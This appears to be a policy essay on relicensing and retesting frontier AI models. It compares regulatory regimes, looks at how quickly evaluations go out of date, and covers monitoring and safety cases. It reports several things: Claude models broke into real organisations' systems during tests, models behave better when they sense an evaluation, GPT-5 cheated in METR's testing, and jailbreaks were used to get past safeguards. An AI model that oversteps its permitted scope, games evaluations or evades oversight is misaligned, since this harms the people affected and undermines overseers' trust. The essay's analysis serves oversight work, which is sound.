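Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act, which requires no approval before release. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model crosses a threshold set mainly by the amount of computing used in training. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Europe therefore has firmer rules for retesting hiring software than for retesting the most powerful general-purpose models.

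### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a way to approve some changes to AI medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. Congress authorized it in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. With its application, the manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which has three parts:

- a description of the changes it intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data it will use and the results a new version must achieve
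- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners if the new version still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test cases and doesn't raise more false alarms. If a version meets both conditions, the company can release it without another application, but it can't use the plan to release a version that detects only 87%. If the FDA had approved the software only for adults, the company would have to apply again to extend its use to children.

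Agreeing in advance on which changes are permitted saves regulators from reviewing every small update and makes the manufacturer commit to a pass mark before it sees the results. It also reduces the incentive to describe a large change as minor, which is a problem with aircraft designs. But the FDA still depends on the company to test each version honestly.

The method works best when a device has one main use and a clear measure of success. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer may not know what new abilities further training will produce. A plan could cover a repair to a safety filter fairly easily, but it would be much harder to write one for training meant to make the whole model more capable.

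### Comparing the regimes and proposals

A dash means that the text sets no rule or, for Amodei's plan, that Parekh's summary gives none.

| Regime or proposal | What is approved | Entry test | What triggers another test | When approval expires | Who can withdraw it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, 2023 | AI work above a capability level | Safety standards and independent audits | – | – | A new federal agency |
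| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Release, possibly also development | Risk assessment with outside scrutiny | New information about the model | – | The licensing authority |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing, formally | Voluntary, classified test of cyber abilities | – | – | Nobody under the order, but the Commerce Department used export controls |
| Third Way | Release | Independent safety evaluation | Review continues after release | After a limited time, length not given | The evaluator, either a government office or a licensed auditor |
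| FRONTIER Act | No approval before release | None required for release | An auditor's report of imminent catastrophic risk can lead to an emergency order | – | Secretary of Commerce, by suspending or restricting the model |
| Ball | The developer | Audit against its own safety plan | Audits could be continuous | – | The auditors |
| Amodei | Training and release | Tests for biological, cyber, control and security risks | A new frontier model entering training or internal use needs a risk assessment | – | A qualified agency, by blocking the model |
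| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One AI system for a stated purpose | Conformity assessment, often by the provider | Substantial modification, or expiry of a certificate | Four or five years at most, but never for self-assessed systems | The certifying body can withdraw a certificate, and national authorities can take a system off the market |
| EU AI Act, frontier models | Nothing | The developer's own evaluation | – | – | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
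| FDA change plans | A medical device and its planned changes | Evidence on the device and review of the plan | A significant change outside the plan | No fixed date | FDA |

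## How quickly a test result goes out of date for an AI model

Under the European Union's AI Act, a certificate for an AI system can last four or five years. A test of a model may stop being a good guide much sooner, depending on what has happened since:

- Nobody has changed the model.
- The developer has altered it through further training, new tools or new instructions.
- The developer has replaced it with a successor, a new model that may behave quite differently.

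### When the model stays the same

Training stores a model's abilities in a long list of numbers called weights. The weights don't change with disuse, so a model that nobody has run for two years works as well as it did before. Skill decay, the main reason for retesting private pilots and people trained in CPR, doesn't apply to AI models.

An old test result can mislead even when the model hasn't changed, because people find new uses for the model and new ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's Fable presumably didn't change when another company found a jailbreak, but officials' view of it changed completely.

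Better tests can also change what people know about a model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. The results don't contradict each other, because the targets differed and a setup error gave the model a head start in AISI's test. But a regulator who had seen only Irregular's result could have underestimated the model.

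The danger from an unchanged model can fall too. A model that could break into many networks in June may get into few of them a year later if software companies fix the flaws it exploits.

### When the developer alters it

Developers often keep a model's name while changing its weights. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested on the same simulated attack. The earlier version completed it in three of ten attempts and the later one in six of ten. Chance would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement. But the later version was also the first model to get through a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

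New tools can matter as much as new training. A model that only writes text can explain how to attack a network, but if someone connects it to a program that runs commands, it can carry out the attack. An instruction to finish tasks without asking permission could also change its behavior without any training.

Laws differ on which changes count as minor or substantial, but few changes make every earlier result obsolete. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it measured what the models could do, not what the public could get them to do. If OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, AISI's result would still hold, but any earlier measurement of how often the model refuses dangerous requests would be out of date. OpenAI already reruns old jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra to check that they still fail. These tests can catch old problems that return, but they can't find new jailbreaks.

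### When a successor replaces it

Test results carry over poorly from one model to the next. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber abilities "High", the level below "Critical", but could not rule out "Critical" for its successor, Astra. OpenAI also found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests.

The nonprofit METR measures how fast successive models improve. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures to find its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of the best models on mostly software tasks is doubling about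 every 3.6 months.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, a year contains about 3.3 doublings (12 ÷ 3.6), which is about a tenfold increase (2^3.3 ≈ 10). The table shows the same calculation for other intervals.

| Time since the test | Growth in time horizon | Where the interval appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 1.8-fold | Longest minimum wait in Amodei's plan |
| 1 year | 10-fold | Reactor operators' operating test |
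| 2 years | 100-fold | Private pilots' flight review |
| 4 years | 10,000-fold | Longest EU certificate for sensitive uses |

The last row is not a forecast, because the trend may well break before then, though nobody knows when. METR's latest figure for public models is up to 27 hours, and 10,000 times that is about 135 years of full-time work.

These figures compare each year's best models with those of the year before. An unchanged model doesn't become ten times as capable in a year, so the trend is of little use in deciding how long to trust a test of it. The trend matters much more for a developer's license, because a company that earned one by handling this year's models safely could be training far more capable ones when the license comes up for renewal. Its good management would still count in its favor, but its security might no longer be adequate for the new models.

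The growth rate seems fairly solid. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a 10% change either way gives growth of about 8-fold to 13-fold a year.

A tenfold increase in time horizon is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the measures on which it found an acceleration are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that at an 80% success rate, task lengths projected from benchmarks were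 33 times those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times those Google saw. A two-year-old test of a company's models still looks out of date, but a tenfold longer horizon doesn't mean the models are ten times as dangerous.

### How tests wear out

A driving test can stay useful for decades even if nearly everyone passes, because it checks for a minimum level of skill. With a test for dangerous abilities, the developer hopes the model will fail, since failure suggests that it lacks those abilities. Once models start to pass, the test can no longer provide that reassurance.

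AISI's network tests show how quickly a result can go out of date. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's test attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on it, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

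Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to build. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The network can still separate the two Astra models by speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But success rates can't show how much stronger the next model is. Real networks may also be harder targets, because no security team was watching this one, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

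AI models have also reached or come close to the maximum score on other tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. New questions can make a test useful again for a while. When OpenAI used a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, the model scored only 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company's commentary.

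A test can also lose its value because of its own defects. In February 2026 OpenAI said this had happened to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. The NRC has the same concern about questions being seen in advance when it inspects reactor operators' exams.

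Replacing outdated tests takes a lot of human work. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). If the best model had a time horizon of one hour when such a test appeared, then three doublings later, after about 11 months, the best model would complete half of the eight-hour tasks. Timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of work. When METR added longer tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 that took eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

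AI isn't much help in writing the tests yet, though it might be eventually. In METR's November update, researchers scored new evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Behavior outside the test

Even a recent test may not predict what a model does in use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

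The tests were designed to measure whether Claude could hack, not whether it would stop when the target turned out to be a real company. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released versions, so the incidents don't show how often those versions would do the same.

Rare failures are hard to catch with a test of ordinary size. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned"*. At that rate of one run in 23,500, a test of 1,000 runs would have only a 4% chance of including a failure. The rate may have been much higher among runs that had internet access, since Anthropic searched every run in which it thought access was possible.

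The first search also missed some connected runs. Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only while gathering records to share with METR in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in safety documents for earlier models. Like Colgan Air with its captain's failed checks, it had evidence of a weakness before that weakness led to serious trouble.

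Some models seem to recognize when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves better whenever it notices a test, it can pass and still misbehave in use, just as a reckless driver can pass a road test by driving carefully for the examiner. Repeating the test wouldn't help unless the new version looked more like ordinary use. A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. Claude might have been more careful if its instructions hadn't described the real internet as a simulation.

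Evaluators can partly check for this kind of problem. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review suggested that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but it found many cases of cheating.

### What is easier with a model than with a driver

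A regulator could retest an AI model far more often than it could retest a driver. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy 12 times in four days, and the quickest run cost about $50. The model's weights stayed the same, so it didn't improve with practice the way people often do. But building the test costs much more than running it, and evaluators are scarce. METR says it measures some models long after release and skips others because its capacity is limited.

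Developers can also monitor a model while it works, whereas no state could afford to put an observer in every car. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra include monitoring all of the model's activity, including its written reasoning, and an alignment test that can block the company's own staff from using it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

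If monitoring finds a problem, a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone at once, whereas a driver whose license California has suspended may keep driving. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's central system for research jobs, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall or stop the copies that other people run.

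The drawback is that one approval covers a vast number of copies with the same faults, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. When an examiner wrongly passes a driver, one more unsafe person is on the road, but a model that fails once in 23,500 runs would fail more than 400 times a day if people ran it 10 million times a day. A jailbreak that works on one copy will usually work on the others. A repair can also reach every copy quickly, provided the developer still controls them.

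### Keeping the safety argument up to date

Some developers are starting to repeat their safety reviews as a model moves from training to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage.

The company also wants to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documents may fall well short of what a reactor owner would need.

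A safety case can be more useful than a dated certificate because it states what the approval depends on. Suppose a developer argues in March that its model is safe to release because it can't break into a hardened network. In May, an outside test shows that it can. The argument no longer holds, even if the approval has ten months left, and the developer must now show that its safeguards can prevent misuse.

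Reviewers can make a review last longer by leaving a margin. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 considered the risk from near-future models as well as GPT-5 itself. If a danger would arise only at four times the current time horizon, a developer's models would need two doublings to reach that point, which would take about seven months in total on METR's trend. But progress on a particular ability can be much more abrupt, as it was on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

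Reviewers can also examine the company as a whole, including models it hasn't released. METR did this at Anthropic in October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's main finding, which is that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, a regulator who had chosen a retest interval to suit the earlier rate would now need to halve it.

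Outsiders can't fully check that finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the reviewers could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but a regulator would need the unredacted evidence before relying on such a review to renew a license.
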